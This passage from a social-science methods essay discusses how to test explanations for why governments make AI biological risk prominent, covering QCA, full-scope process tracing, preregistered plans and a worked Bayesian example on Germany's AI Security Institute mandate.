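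Ragin suggests filling some empty rows by reasoning about what would have happened. An assumption is "easy" if it adds a condition that should only help produce the outcome. For example, Britain spends heavily on testing without a binding law. If laws encourage testing, Britain would also spend heavily with one, so the researcher can leave the lack of a law out of the explanation. But this assumption is wrong if Britain spends more because it has no law. Another article in the same issue as Bennett's warns that when QCA's many assumptions fail, its results can bear "shockingly little resemblance" to reality.

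Ragin suggests qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for 5 to 50 cases or more. Three is too few, and QCA's main use here is to show the researcher which kinds of government to look for next.

### Studying every case in a stated scope

Another way to avoid handpicking cases is to define a scope and trace the process in every case within it. The political scientist Dale Copeland did this for 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, and concluded that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them.

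The choice of governments to study depends on the claim. To test whether a biodefense bureaucracy is enough to make AI biological risk prominent, a researcher needs to study every government that has one, including those that ignore AI. To test whether a biodefense bureaucracy is necessary, the researcher needs to study every government where the risk is prominent. Both groups are probably small enough to study each government individually.

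Suppose 12 governments test models for biological misuse. In 7 of them a biodefense agency asked for the tests first, 3 copied another government, and the records of 2 are closed. The biodefense explanation holds in 7 to 9 of the 12, or 58% to 75%. The study includes every case, so there is no sampling error, though the researcher may have misread some cases. This design also handles copying better than a statistical comparison does, because the researcher can see copying in the records and code it separately. It requires years of archive work in several languages, and the result applies only to governments inside the scope.

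### What to write down before collecting data

Researchers who have already read the documents can always find an explanation that fits them. A dated plan, posted where others can see it, makes that harder. It should contain:

- the claim, the governments and the dates it covers, and the measure of prominence
- every rival explanation the researcher takes seriously, with a prior for each
- the evidence to look for, where to look, and how likely it is under each explanation
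- a rule for telling "doesn't exist" from "not yet public"
- a rule for counting documents or governments that copied one another
- the result that would make the researcher give up the claim

A plan should leave room for new explanations, because process tracing usually turns up some that nobody had thought of. When that happens, Fairfield and Charman advise adding the new explanation, assigning fresh priors and redoing the analysis. Keeping the old version of the plan lets readers see which explanations came before the evidence and which came after.

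Germany offers a chance to do this before the outcome is known. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, counts the institute's mandate among the choices that matter most, and the government has yet to make it. Suppose the permanent mandate does include biological risk. A researcher could write down these chances today:

| Explanation | Earliest official proposal comes from a biodefense body | Proposal cites the British institute |
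|---|---|---|
| Biodefense agencies asked for it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Germany copied Britain | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Industry or researchers asked for it | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A biodefense body here could be the military laboratory or the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency. With equal priors, and treating the two pieces of evidence as independent under each explanation, the possible results are already fixed:

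| What the researcher finds | Biodefense agencies | Copying | Industry or researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense proposal, no British model | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Biodefense proposal that cites Britain | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Other proposal that cites Britain | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Neither | 28% | 18% | 54% |

Anyone who thinks these chances are wrong can object now, before anyone knows which row will apply. The plan should also cover the case where the mandate leaves out biology, which would be further evidence that a biodefense laboratory isn't enough.
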